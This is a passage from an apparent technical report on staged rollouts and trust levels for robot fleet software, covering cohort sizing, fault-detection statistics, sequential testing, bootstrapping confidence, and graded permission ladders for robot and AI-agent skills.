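Another solution is a transitional version that supports both methods. *Canary Release* recommends this approach, called parallel change, for servers whose users have different app versions. An arm running the transitional version would both pull and send the message when receiving a vial, and would accept either signal when giving one. Once every arm had this version, a later update could remove the old method. This avoids the deadlock, but the engineers must still check that each signal reliably means the vial is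 secure, and they need to know which version every robot has. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026) similarly lists version visibility, compatibility and the retirement of old versions among the things a fleet must coordinate, although its evaluation used only a small prototype fleet.

Robots can affect each other even if they never exchange objects. If robots running a new navigation version stop too often in a narrow aisle, robots on the old version have to wait behind them. Both groups slow down, so a comparison between them may show no difference. The gates should therefore include fixed limits, such as a minimum number of deliveries per hour across the site, as well as comparisons between versions.

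### Services that every robot shares

If a robot's model runs on remote computers, an update to the model can change the robot's behaviour without changing anything on the robot. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* work this way, which is called cloud inference. If an operator replaced the only copy of a shared cloud model, every robot that depended on it would start using the new version at once.

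Gao and colleagues describe a way to keep policy versions separate. Each request to the server and each reply identifies the robot and its policy version. A robot changes version only after its own compatibility check and at a suitable moment in its work. The operator can then move robots to the new model a few at a time, but the servers need enough memory and computing power for both models. If the new model overloads the servers, robots on the old version will get slower replies too.

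Some services cannot be updated robot by robot. For example, a single version of a warehouse traffic program has to direct all the robots at a site, because two versions might send robots into the same junction. The smallest cohort is therefore a whole site. A company with several warehouses can update them one at a time, while a company with only one can do a shadow run before the switch but has to rely on a before-and-after comparison afterward.

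*Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026), a presentation on humanoid robots in warehouses and factories, equates cloud dependency on one slide with "blast radius", meaning how far the effects of a single fault can spread. An operator who stages updates to the robots but replaces shared cloud services all at once therefore leaves some of the most far-reaching changes out of the staged rollout.

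### What fleet tools offer in 2026

According to Viam's documentation, the platform has no built-in canary or percentage-based rollout. By default, each machine downloads the latest version of every module and model when it next synchronises its configuration, which is close to an all-at-once release. Viam suggests instead using two tags that point to versions of a shared configuration. Test machines follow the "development" tag and production machines follow "stable". After checking the test machines, the operator moves the "stable" tag, and all production machines update. This adds a manual check before the production release, but no intermediate stages. The fleet dashboard doesn't show which version each machine is running, so the operator has to query the machines with code.

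Mender's *Managing fleets of connected devices with Phased Rollout* describes a tool that divides the fleet into phases. Typical phases cover 5%, 15% and 80% of the devices and start two days apart. An operator can abort the rollout if problems appear. As described, though, the next phase starts after the delay whether or not anyone has checked the results, so the operator has to check them and decide whether the rollout should continue.

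With Smith, the system described in Teton's *Deployments*, an operator selects a few canary devices, checks that they are healthy and then confirms the release for the rest. Engineers can also mark a version as a release candidate, which prevents it from ever reaching the whole fleet. Beacon, a small robot deployment tool, has no staged rollout. It watches a new program for 30 seconds and restores the previous one if the program exits in that time. This can catch a crash at startup, but not a policy that keeps running and drops vials.

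Bogle and Corpuz of Agility Robotics, a humanoid robot maker, list remote delivery of software, models and calibrations among the requirements for their platform. They do not mention cohorts or gates in their slides.

These tools mainly manage delivery, so the operator still has to compare physical results, such as grasp failures on each gripper revision. Dataplicity, another vendor of device-management software, advises operators to ask how many machines a failure count is drawn from and whether the failures cluster in one hardware group. It considers a rollout complete when the operator understands the state of every eligible machine, which may be long after the last update command is sent.

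There is also little experimental evidence from real robots. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) proposes a canary procedure for robots and other embodied agents, but its tests used a single simulated arm, and the first trial on a physical arm is still future work.

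## How large each stage should be and how long it should last

A stage can reveal a fault only if the fault occurs during that stage. The chance of that depends on exposure, which is the number of robots running the new version multiplied by the days they run it. For example, a hypothetical company has 5,000 warehouse robots, and a new navigation version makes a robot freeze in an aisle about once in 2,000 robot-days. Robots never freeze on the old version, so a single freeze is enough to reveal the fault.

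### The chance of seeing a fault

Let p be the chance of a freeze on one robot-day, here 1/2,000 or 0.0005. If robot-days are independent of each other, n of them all pass without a freeze with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one freeze = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Running 50 robots for a week gives 350 robot-days and a 16% chance of seeing at least one freeze, while running 500 gives 3,500 robot-days and an 83% chance. If the company updated the whole fleet, it could expect 2.5 freezes a day. Reaching a 95% chance of seeing a freeze takes about 6,000 robot-days, which is four months with 50 robots or 12 days with 500.

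Ten weeks with 50 robots also give 3,500 robot-days, so they are as likely to reveal the fault as one week with 500. With the smaller cohort, fewer robots can freeze while the company is stopping the update.

This assumes that people recognise the freeze as something new. Suppose the old version already freezes once in 500 robot-days for other reasons, and the update adds one more freeze per 2,000. The company then has to detect a 25% increase by comparing two groups. Each group needs about 111,000 robot-days for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That would take more than six weeks with half the fleet on each version. If nobody could mistake the new freezes for the old ones, 3,200 robot-days would give the same 80% chance.

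Detailed records can therefore save more time than a larger cohort, and they also affect how trustworthy the result is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs from a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. If the log records that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a hazard or braked unnecessarily, the analysis can be dangerously optimistic, even when the analyst tries to be cautious.

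### What a clean week rules out

Suppose the 50 robots finish their week without a freeze. To see what this rules out, find the rate at which such a clean week would have been only 5% likely, by setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about 3.0 and:

95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It applies only when no events have occurred. After one event, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

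| Robots running for a clean week | Robot-days | Upper limit on the rate | Freezes per day in the whole fleet at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 1 in 117 robot-days | 43 |
| 500 | 3,500 | 1 in 1,167 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 35,000 | 1 in 11,667 | 0.43 |

So a first week without failures could still be followed by 43 freezes a day after full release. It does rule out major faults, such as one that stops every robot once a month.

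The 95% describes the method, which gives a limit below the true rate in at most 5% of cases. It does not mean that this version's rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that such a probability requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

### Looking at the results every day

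Operators usually check the results before a stage ends. If they compare the old and new versions with an ordinary significance test, they might set it to raise a false alarm in 5% of trials where the versions are equally good. That rate applies only if they check once. Each additional check can turn up a random difference large enough to raise an alarm, so if they stop at the first alarm, the overall false alarm rate rises above 5%.

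*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022), a paper from Netflix, shows how repeated testing increases false alarms. It reports 100 simulated comparisons between two identical versions, tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. A sequential test, which accounts for repeated testing, raised none.

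A simple sequential test works like a bet. Suppose the old navigation version takes a wrong turn once in 200 robot-days, and the operator worries that the new one does so twice as often. After k wrong turns in n robot-days, the operator calculates how much better the data fit the doubled rate than the old one:

ratio = 2^k × e^(−n/200)

The ratio starts at 1. If the new version is no worse, the ratio goes up and down but its expected value stays at 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator looks, so setting the alarm at 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

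After 350 robot-days, seven wrong turns would set off this alarm, while a test planned for a single check at that point would need only five. Checking early means that more evidence is needed to raise an alarm, even with more elaborate methods. Lindon and colleagues draw a band around each version's measured distribution and raise an alarm when the two bands no longer overlap. With their formula, the sequential band at 1,000 observations is about twice as wide as a band for a single check, so it needs roughly four times as much data for the same precision.

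In return, the operator can stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong. In one Netflix trial, the test took about 65 seconds to detect that a new version made videos start later. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented playback on some devices. Lindon and colleagues estimate that their previous method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

Netflix gets these times from a very large volume of viewing. A robot fleet may wait days for the same number of events, and conditions change in the meantime. Lindon and colleagues acknowledge this problem when events arrive slowly, because their test assumes that the typical gap between events stays the same. They suggest comparing each version's share of the events instead. If equal numbers of robots run each version on similar work and the versions are equally good, each wrong turn is equally likely to come from either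 group, even on a busy day when both counts rise.

### Choosing the next stage from the results

In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) combine a sequential test with rules for the size of the next stage. In their example from Uber, a new app feature goes to 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100% of users, one day at a time. Until the last stage, a control group of equal size keeps the old version. The software checks for a regression every hour.

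They found that one user's sessions tend to resemble each other, so the test raised too many false alarms when it treated every session as independent. They corrected this by measuring how much the results changed when they left out one group of users at a time. Robot data need a similar correction, since a thousand picks by one arm give less information about a fleet than ten picks by each of a hundred arms.

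Zhao and colleagues tried three rules for expanding a rollout. The time-based rule follows a fixed timetable unless there is an alarm. The power-based rule calculates how many users the test needs to detect the smallest difference that matters. The risk-based rule chooses the largest stage for which the chance of exceeding a set loss stays below a limit, here 10%. They ran each rule 200 times on real session data without a regression, and another 200 times after artificially changing one measure, which averages 70%, by about a twentieth of its value.

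| Rule | False alarms | Regressions detected | Average hours to detection | Average hours to release a good version fully | Regression trials over the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable, slower | 1% | 97% | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Timetable, faster | 1% | 99% | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 1.5% | 99% | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 1% | 99% | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based rule was the fastest, and it exceeded the loss limit no more often than the slower timetable. But in a second set of trials, with synthetic data, it exceeded the limit in about 10% of cases, compared with 5% for the slower timetable. The rule uses all the risk the operator allows. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a timetable, which is easier to build and understand. Detecting the regression took roughly 10,000 sessions even though it affected a very common outcome, so a regression that caused rare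 collisions would take far longer to detect.

The risk-based idea can still set stage sizes for the 5,000 robots. Suppose the company accepts at most a 10% chance that the expected number of freezes in the next stage is above five. If it treats every freeze rate as equally plausible before the trial, then after 350 robot-days without a freeze there is a 10% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 152 robot-days. At that rate, five freezes take 760 robot-days, so the next cohort should be about 109 robots for a week. If every week is free of freezes, the following cohorts are about 344, 1,090 and 3,460 robots, roughly tripling each time. Going straight from 50 robots to 500 for a week would mean accepting a 10% chance that the expected number of freezes is 23 or more.

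After three weeks, the company has about 3,500 robot-days of exposure and an 83% chance of having seen the fault, as it would after one week with 500 robots. This takes two weeks longer, but the company never has more than 344 robots at risk.

Little newer work addresses stage lengths for learned models. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that most research on canary releases concerns ordinary software. When the data a model sees are changing, conditions shift while the old and new versions are being compared, and the new version may have learned from the same corrupted data that prompted the update. The paper therefore treats the length of the comparison and the margin for rollback as settings to test by experiment.

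### Bootstrapping confidence

Every staged rollout relies on the idea that safe operation on a small scale justifies operation on a larger one. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how much larger that scale can be. Their main example is a growing fleet of self-driving vehicles.

They assume that each unit of operation, such as a robot-day, has the same independent chance of a mishap. They also assume that no mishap has happened so far, and that the assessor had some justified confidence P beforehand that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If there is a fault, let s be the chance that it causes a mishap on one robot-day. After a clean period, the probability that the next period is also clean is:

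[P + (1 − P)(1 − s)^(past + future)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − s)^past]

Nobody knows s, so the method uses the value that makes a clean future least likely. That value is intermediate, because a fault with a very high s would probably have appeared already, and one with a very low s will probably stay hidden for a while longer. If P is 90% and the future period is five times as long as the past one, the probability of a clean future is at least 94%. Raising that minimum to 95% requires a P of about 92%.

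For the warehouse robots, 350 clean robot-days would then support another 1,750, which the company could use on 250 robots for a week or on the whole fleet for about eight hours. A growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner than one of constant size. If a manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so one clean year supports only about another 1.45 years instead of five.

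Gradual growth helps here as well. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the period it can be confident about to 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months.

The results depend heavily on P. To be 95% confident that the clean record will continue for 100 times as long as it has lasted, the assessor must start with a P of almost 95%, so the record adds very little. If the robots do have the freezing fault, there is a 58% chance of a freeze in the next 1,750 robot-days. The 95% describes what the assessor can reasonably believe, and it gives no protection if the initial belief was wrong.

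A high P is difficult to justify for a learned controller. Bishop and colleagues think it is plausible for a very simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects an obstacle, but not for complex driving software. For such software, they replace the claim of no fault with a claim that mishaps are very rare, which works only for short periods. They also note that careful development has led to badly wrong expectations before. The early Space Shuttle software failed to start properly about once in 67 flights, and the first Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes supporting strong enough prior beliefs for self-driving cars as an unsolved problem.

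Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, rejects the approach for public roads. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that bootstrapping from test exposure puts road users at undue risk, even if it starts from a belief that the system is probably perfect. He says phased update releases "have the same problem". He proposes bootstrapping from the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, instead of from vehicle testing.

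The objection is strongest when the gate depends on counting the harm itself. For a fault that injures someone once in 2,000 robot-days, the first clear sign is then an injury. An operator can reduce this risk by watching for warning signs such as emergency stops. If there are 100 emergency stops for every injury, 50 robots will record about 17 stops in a week. But someone still has to show that fewer emergency stops mean fewer injuries, and Bishop and colleagues describe the link between such indicators and actual safety as a major concern. Bootstrapping can help an operator decide how fast to expand a version, but the version must already have a good safety argument from another source.

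### When the future differs from the past

The assumption that risk is constant fails most obviously when the software changes. Bishop and colleagues say that for vehicles under rapid development, their model applies only to the short periods between upgrades. A company that updates its robots every two weeks can therefore collect at most two weeks of evidence about each version.

It could also count the old version's record if it could show that the new version is at least as safe. This is hard to show for retrained models because a better average can hide new failures, as happened with the glossy mailers. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* likewise argues that a self-driving car's good statistical record may not continue if an update introduces a major safety problem.

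The surroundings change as well. Bishop and colleagues warn against predicting winter safety from summer driving, and note that a single test vehicle cannot sample every region where a fleet will operate. This error is especially likely with the first cohort in a rollout. Fifty robots in one warehouse can produce 350 robot-days without encountering a ramp, in which case the calculated limit does not apply to ramps.

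One response is to count exposure separately for each condition. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for machine-learning components in safety-related systems, estimates the chance of failure for each situation rather than one overall rate. If only 35 of the 350 robot-days involve wet floors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 failure in 12 robot-days on wet floors, ten times the overall limit. But the company needs much more data to cover every condition well.

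A single mishap also ends this kind of bootstrapping, because the method starts from the possibility that there is no fault, and a mishap rules that out. This may be reasonable early in a rollout, but any large fleet will eventually have accidents, even if it is acceptably safe. The operator will then need methods that estimate the accident rate from several events.

### When delay does more harm than haste

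Longer stages give better evidence, but they keep most robots on the old version for longer. Suppose the update fixes a fault that does h harm per robot per day, but has a probability q of adding a new fault that does H harm per robot per day. Assume for now that the company takes D days to find a new fault, whether it updates the whole fleet or only a small cohort.

For each robot outside the cohort, waiting costs h × D. Updating it immediately would cost q × H × D on average. The D cancels, so staging pays when:

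qH > h

If h is one cent and H is one dollar of damage per robot per day, staging is worthwhile when q is above 1%. With 50 robots in the first cohort and D at seven days, delaying the update for the other 4,950 costs about $350. At q = 2%, the delay prevents about $690 of expected damage, so it is worthwhile. At q = 0.5%, it prevents only about $170, and the company should release the update to everyone at once.

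The assumption behind this result favours small cohorts, because faults actually take longer to find in them. Suppose the new fault is the freeze, which happens once in 2,000 robot-days and costs $2,000 each time, so that H is still a dollar a day. The first freeze happens whether or not the company stages the update. Staging prevents only the further harm from freezes in the other robots between the first freeze and the end of the rollback, and only if the first freeze happens during the stage.

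Let T be the length of the stage, d the chance that the stage reveals the fault, and r the number of days needed to stop the update after the first freeze. For each robot outside the cohort, staging costs h × T and saves q × d × r × H on average. It pays when:

q × d × r × H > h × T

The earlier rule is the special case where the stage always reveals the fault and r equals T. The table uses the same h and H, with r set to one day.

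| First stage | Chance of revealing the fault (d) | Staging pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robots, 7 days | 16% | 44% |
| 500 robots, 7 days | 83% | 8.5% |
| 500 robots, 1 day | 22% | 4.5% |
| 2,500 robots, 1 day | 71% | 1.4% |

The formula is rough when q is large, because it ignores what happens to the original repair after the company withdraws a faulty update. Even so, a week with 50 robots is clearly a poor defence against a fault this rare, since the stage will probably miss it while everyone else waits for the repair. Staging is more attractive when the company responds more slowly. If it needed a week to stop the update, the figure for 50 robots would fall from 44% to about 6%.

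Small cohorts work much better against faults that show up quickly than against slow ones. For example, a fault might stop every robot within an hour and cost $100 per robot per day. Fifty robots will reveal it in an hour. If the company also needs an hour to stop the update, that short stage saves more than it costs even if only slightly more than one update in 10,000 has such a fault. So running an update on a few robots for a few hours, then moving to much larger cohorts, is often better than running it on a few robots for several weeks.

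The company also has to know q, and even a good release history may not show that q is low. If none of its last 50 updates added a serious fault, q could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. The company would need about 300 updates without a serious fault to show that q is below 1%.

### Urgent security patches

For a security patch, h can rise suddenly. It may be close to zero before anyone attacks the weakness, but once attackers start using it, the expected damage might be a dollar per unpatched robot per day, the same as H for the freezing fault. Staging to catch a freeze would then never be worthwhile, because q would have to exceed 100%. A one-hour stage to catch the fault that stops every robot would still be worthwhile if more than 1% of patches had such a fault.

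It is usually sensible to shorten the stages to minutes or hours and keep a brief check for gross faults. Releasing the patch to the first cohort may also increase the danger for everyone else, since an attacker who obtains the new files can compare them with the old ones to find the weakness. If the company can temporarily close the affected network port, h falls and the trial can run longer.

Routine staggering does little to make patching faster. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026), an analysis of how companies patch their computers, compares monthly releases with continuous patching that has the same average delay. Patching every machine on the same day each month lowered the limit of what patching can keep up with by 5.2%. Splitting the machines into two, four or eight evenly spaced groups, each still patched monthly, lowered it by 5.0%. Near the limit, staggering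 could help or hurt. How long each machine waits matters more than whether they all wait for the same date.

### Faults that no feasible stage will show

Some faults are too rare for a staged rollout to catch reliably. If a fault occurs once in a million robot-days, the whole fleet of 5,000 would have to run for 600 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Fatal car crashes are another example. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

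Prior evidence reduces the distance required, but it is still impractical for one update. If assessors were already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than the target, they would still need 69 million miles. A stage without failures adds almost no evidence about faults like these, so the operator has to rely on design, simulation and warning signs.

Other faults depend on the date or the weather. Running an update on 5,000 robots for a week in June gives 35,000 robot-days of data but doesn't test the update on ice. Adding more robots won't fix this, although testing in a cold store or another climate may help. The robotaxi recalls over flooded roads and construction zones also involved conditions that a short trial can miss. Some software faults appear only after a certain amount of time. A counter that stores milliseconds in 32 bits overflows after 49.7 days, so a robot could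 pass a six-week stage and fail in the eighth week. Engineers can test for this in an afternoon by setting the counter forward.

The formula for the chance of seeing a fault does not work when robots fail together. Suppose the freeze has the same average rate as before, but it strikes every updated robot on the same day, one day in 2,000. A week-long stage now has a 0.35% chance of revealing it, whether the stage has 50 robots or 500, because the extra robots only repeat the same test. If the freeze strikes after full release, all 5,000 robots stop at once. Keeping part of the fleet on the old version would leave some robots working, but would require supporting two versions.

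A small cohort also cannot reveal overload. If a new version downloads a map every time it starts, the server may handle 50 robots but fail when 5,000 restart after a power cut. Moving one whole warehouse to the new version would reveal congestion within that building. If all the warehouses share a server, the company also needs to load-test it with 5,000 simulated robots before the last stage.

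## Trust levels for capabilities

In a staged rollout, the operator decides how many robots should run a new version. A trust level, which grades the evidence behind a version, helps the operator decide how much freedom the version should have on each robot. For example, the operator can require a certain grade before the version may work without supervision. A new grasping skill might need only a low grade to enter the first cohort, and good results from that cohort could raise its grade.

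### What a trust level attaches to

Suppose a grasping skill has a good record in a warehouse. Engineers retrain it on newer data, and later install the retrained version on arms with a wider gripper. Whether the old record still counts depends on what the trust level is assigned to.

If the trust level is attached to the grasping skill's name, a retrained version inherits it before performing a single grasp. The new version could fail on cases the old one handled correctly (negative flips) or need different hardware. In *ECM Contracts*, Qin and colleagues describe an upgraded grasping skill that accepts the same inputs as before but now needs a graphics processor, which some robots may not have.

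If a trust level applies to only one version of a skill, a retrained version has to qualify for its own. But moving the same version to a wider gripper changes neither the weights nor the version number, so the skill would keep its trust level on hardware where nobody has tested it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the company Xspark AI and four universities, warns that validating a skill on one gripper does not establish that it is ready for another.

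Attaching the level to the full configuration solves both problems, but every arm has its own calibration. Each arm would therefore need a separate record, and a routine recalibration would invalidate it. One compromise is to group configurations that tests have shown to behave alike. The record could require exact weights, controller code, gripper revision and camera mount, but accept any calibration within a stated tolerance. An arm recalibrated within that tolerance would then keep its level unless its gripper was also replaced with a different revision.

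A publisher could also have a trust level. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026), a design for sharing skills among AI agents, keeps one score for each set of skills and another for the agent that submitted it. Separate scores are useful because a publisher's good record may justify a quicker review, but it doesn't show that a retrained grasp works or that it suits a wider gripper.

Trust in a user is separate from trust in a capability. A senior technician may have permission to try an untested grasp in a fenced cell, but the grasp is still untested. Some AI companies similarly limit their models' most powerful functions to approved users, but approving a user adds no evidence about the functions.

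It is therefore best to assign a trust level to one version on one group of configurations, for a stated task and environment. The Xspark survey uses a similar combination and adds the robot's authority, meaning what it may do and who supervises it.

### Six levels for robots

The survey proposes six levels, T0 to T5. Each includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What the evidence supports | What people still have to do |
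|---|---|---|
| T0, none | No claim, even if demonstrations look good | Disclose any help the robot received and its known failures |
| T1, constrained | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within independent limits on force, speed and workspace | Supervise continuously |
| T2, partial | Selected skills, with monitoring and a controlled stop after a recognised fault | Take over in time when needed |
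| T3, conditional | A complete task under validated conditions, including recovery from specified problems | Help when the robot asks |
| T4, high | Several tasks or combinations of skills, including a defined set of foreseeable failures | Nothing immediate during those failures |
| T5, sustained | Continued trust as models, tasks, equipment and sites change | Review each change and the evidence for it |

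An assessor considers how well the robot does the task, how much risk remains, how dependable the whole machine is, how strong the evidence is, and how well people manage the robot in use. The weakest safety-critical item limits the trust level, so a robot that grasps extremely well but has no reliable way to stop would get a low level. A robot can lose its level if evidence expires, monitoring fails, an incident remains unresolved, or the configuration or environment changes.

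This scale suits whole tasks better than single skills because it mixes the strength of the evidence with the breadth of the job. T3 requires responsibility for a complete task, so by these definitions a skill that only closes the gripper could not rise above T2, however many successful grasps supported it. The survey suggests that a narrow industrial system could reach T4 in a tightly controlled setting, although its definition of T4 refers to multiple tasks or combinations of skills. T5 instead mainly grades the process for managing changes.

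The survey leaves numerical thresholds to standards for each field and presents the levels as a tool for analysis rather than a certification scheme. Until such standards exist, two assessors could give the same robot different levels.

### Release channels and compatibility classes

In *ECM Contracts*, Qin and colleagues label each release with a compatibility class, which describes what changed since the last version, and a release channel, which determines where the release may run. The class comes from comparing the two versions' machine-readable descriptions.

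| Compatibility class | Main change | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compatible | None in the description | Promote |
| Resource-sensitive | Different hardware or computing needs | Validate again |
| Policy-sensitive | Broader permissions | Review the permissions |
| Recovery-sensitive | Different behaviour after a failure | Validate again |
| Breaking | Different interface and behavioural conditions | Adapt the programs that use the skill |

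The classes are stricter than ordinary version numbers, which mainly reflect changes to the interface. An update that makes a skill need more computing power cannot count as a minor release, even if the skill's inputs and outputs stay the same.

None of the table's five definitions covers a release that keeps the same interface but has broader permissions and different recovery behaviour. It is sensible to require both a permission review and new validation for such a release.

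A more serious weakness is that the checks can miss regressions caused by retraining. If only the weights change, the two descriptions may be identical, so the release would count as fully compatible and the prescribed action would be to promote it. The picking model that began dropping glossy mailers could pass this way. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not certify that a skill produces correct results, so the evidence for each release channel has to reveal such regressions.

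| Channel | Description | Compatibility | Runtime rules | Upgrade | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Partial | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Beta | Complete | Limited checks | Limited checks | Limited checks | Recommended |
| Stable | Complete | Verified | Reviewed | Tested | Required |
| Certified | Complete | Verified | Strong review | Tested | Required and traced |

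To move from beta to stable, a release needs a complete description, successful checks with other skills on the intended robots, no unresolved permission changes, and a rollback ready to use. Testing on the intended robots would catch some problems with the wider gripper.

But Qin and colleagues do not define how much testing is enough, so a grasping skill could count as "tested" after ten grasps or ten million. They explain how a release moves up and how it retires, but give no rule for moving it back down. Their experiments tested the program that compares descriptions but did not test the channels, so there is no evidence yet that the channels prevent failures.

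### Permission levels for AI agents

Several 2026 proposals grade the skills of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. These skills are usually packages of instructions or code, and most act on documents and online services.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) grades how much freedom an agent has with each skill. At the "shadow" level, the agent drafts an action but never carries it out. At "assist", a person approves every draft. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person checks a sample of its actions. At "full", it acts freely and people audit the results later. One sales agent could have full freedom to assess potential customers but only shadow-level permission to negotiate contracts. Some actions, such as legal commitments, always need approval.

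*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) grades the evidence instead. A skill starts as "unverified". It becomes "declared" when a trusted signer has examined it and attests that its effects stay within stated limits, and "tested" when it has also passed adversarial tests. The highest level is "formal". The operator sets the level before the agent starts, and the software never raises it during a session.

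The evidence that a capability works should be kept separate from the freedom it is given, because the right amount of freedom also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An operator may have excellent evidence that a skill for handling glass bottles of acid works and still want a person to watch.

Approving each action is also harder with robots. A person can read a draft email before an agent sends it, but cannot approve every small movement of a grasp. A supervisor usually watches the arm and stops it when something goes wrong. The Xspark survey points out that people react too slowly to prevent many collisions and losses of balance, so a supervised robot still needs automatic limits.

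The proposals also differ on how a skill changes level. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, would promote a skill after repeated reliable use and demote it after a single safety violation. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires evidence and a recorded human decision for each promotion, but its system demotes a skill automatically when its quality falls. *The Agentic Company OS* leaves the question open. It makes sense for promotion to be harder than demotion, because a mistaken promotion can injure someone, while a mistaken demotion usually only causes delay.

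### Requests from one robot to another

A robot may also need to use a skill that only another robot has. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* gives the example of a delivery robot that reaches a locked door and asks a second robot to open it. Three conditions have to hold:

- The second robot possesses the skill, meaning that it has the skill installed.
- It advertises the skill, so the skill appears in a registry that the fleet shares.
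- It may accept this particular request, because the trust settings and the runtime rules allow the delivery robot to ask for it.

The second robot then opens the door under its own rules. The delivery robot cannot dictate its movements or relax its limits.

The design also separates the right to make a request, the right to carry it out, the right to interrupt another robot's work, and the duty to record what happened. For example, a robot that may ask another to open a door is not necessarily allowed to interrupt that robot's current job.

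Permission does not pass along a chain, so if robot A may ask B for help and B may ask C, A still has no right to ask C. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) has a related rule for AI agents, under which each step in a chain may keep or tighten the limits from the previous step but may not loosen them. Without such rules, a robot could gain access to a restricted skill through a more trusted robot.

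In *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, withdrawing permission for a skill takes effect at the next request and does not interrupt the skill if it is already running. This avoids stopping a robot halfway through a door. But if the operator withdrew permission because the skill was dangerous, someone would need another way to stop it safely.

The evidence for these trust checks comes from a simulation of four robots that exchanged messages but had no physical bodies. Removing the checks increased conflicts over authority from an average of 1.18 to 1.65 per run, and from 1.20 to 2.85 in a task with restricted inspection areas. It also raised the success rate from 95% to 97%, because the robots no longer refused some requests. The simulation could not show whether any skill worked well on a real robot.

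The registry lists a skill's version, availability and hardware, among other things, but not how strong the evidence for the skill is. An operator could add the trust level, so that a robot carrying something fragile could request only well-tested skills. The registry could also support a staged rollout by letting robots in the first cohort have a new version without advertising it, so that the rest of the fleet doesn't depend on it too early.

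### An example ladder

The ladder below is an example with invented numbers. It applies to one version of a grasping skill, on one group of configurations, in warehouses where people sometimes walk past the robot arms. A dangerous event is anything that could have injured someone.

| Level | Permitted use | Evidence for promotion | Expires after | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simulation | None | Never | Nobody |
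| 1 | Shadow runs | Passed interface checks, runtime-rule checks and sandbox test | 90 days | Release engineer |
| 2 | Control of an arm while a person watches | One week of shadow runs without a forbidden command | 30 days | Release engineer and site manager |
| 3 | Unsupervised work at named sites | 3,000 supervised grasps on at least 20 arms, with no dangerous event and no type of package clearly worse than before | 90 days | Safety reviewer from another team |
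| 4 | Unsupervised work at all similar sites | 30,000 unsupervised grasps on at least 100 arms, under the same conditions | 180 days | Safety reviewer and head of operations |

By the rule of three, 3,000 grasps without a dangerous event give a 95% upper bound of about one event in 1,000 grasps, and 30,000 give a bound of one in 10,000. This assumes that the grasps are independent, so the ladder also sets a minimum number of arms. Even the stricter bound would allow five dangerous events a day at a site that makes 50,000 grasps a day. The force limits therefore have to work independently of the grasping skill at every level.

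Software can lower a version's trust level immediately, but only a person can raise it. A single injury or failure of the force limits returns the version to level 2 on every arm in the group. If monitoring stops working, the version also returns to level 2, so that a person watches instead. When a level expires, the version drops one level until someone reviews recent evidence. Retrained weights or a different gripper start a new record at level 0, although a reviewer may decide that some earlier tests still apply. If nobody is available to watch an arm running a version at level 2, the arm has to stop or use an older version that still has a valid level.

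Other dangerous events lead to demotion only if their rate is too high. The single-violation rule in *SoK* would be hard to use for minor events in a large fleet. If such an event happened once in 100,000 grasps, a fleet making a million grasps a day would have about ten daily, and no version would stay at level 3 for long.

Several parts of this ladder come from published proposals. *The Digital Apprentice* supports human promotion and automatic demotion, and *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* supports the ban on promotion by the software itself. The Xspark survey lists expired evidence, lost monitoring, incidents and changed configurations as reasons for a downgrade. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a trust score that can decay, which could replace a fixed expiry date. The progression from simulation to wider use resembles Qin and colleagues'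 channels. The number of grasps, expiry periods and choice of approvers have no such support, so each company would need to set them according to the harm a bad grasp could do.

### Objections to trust levels

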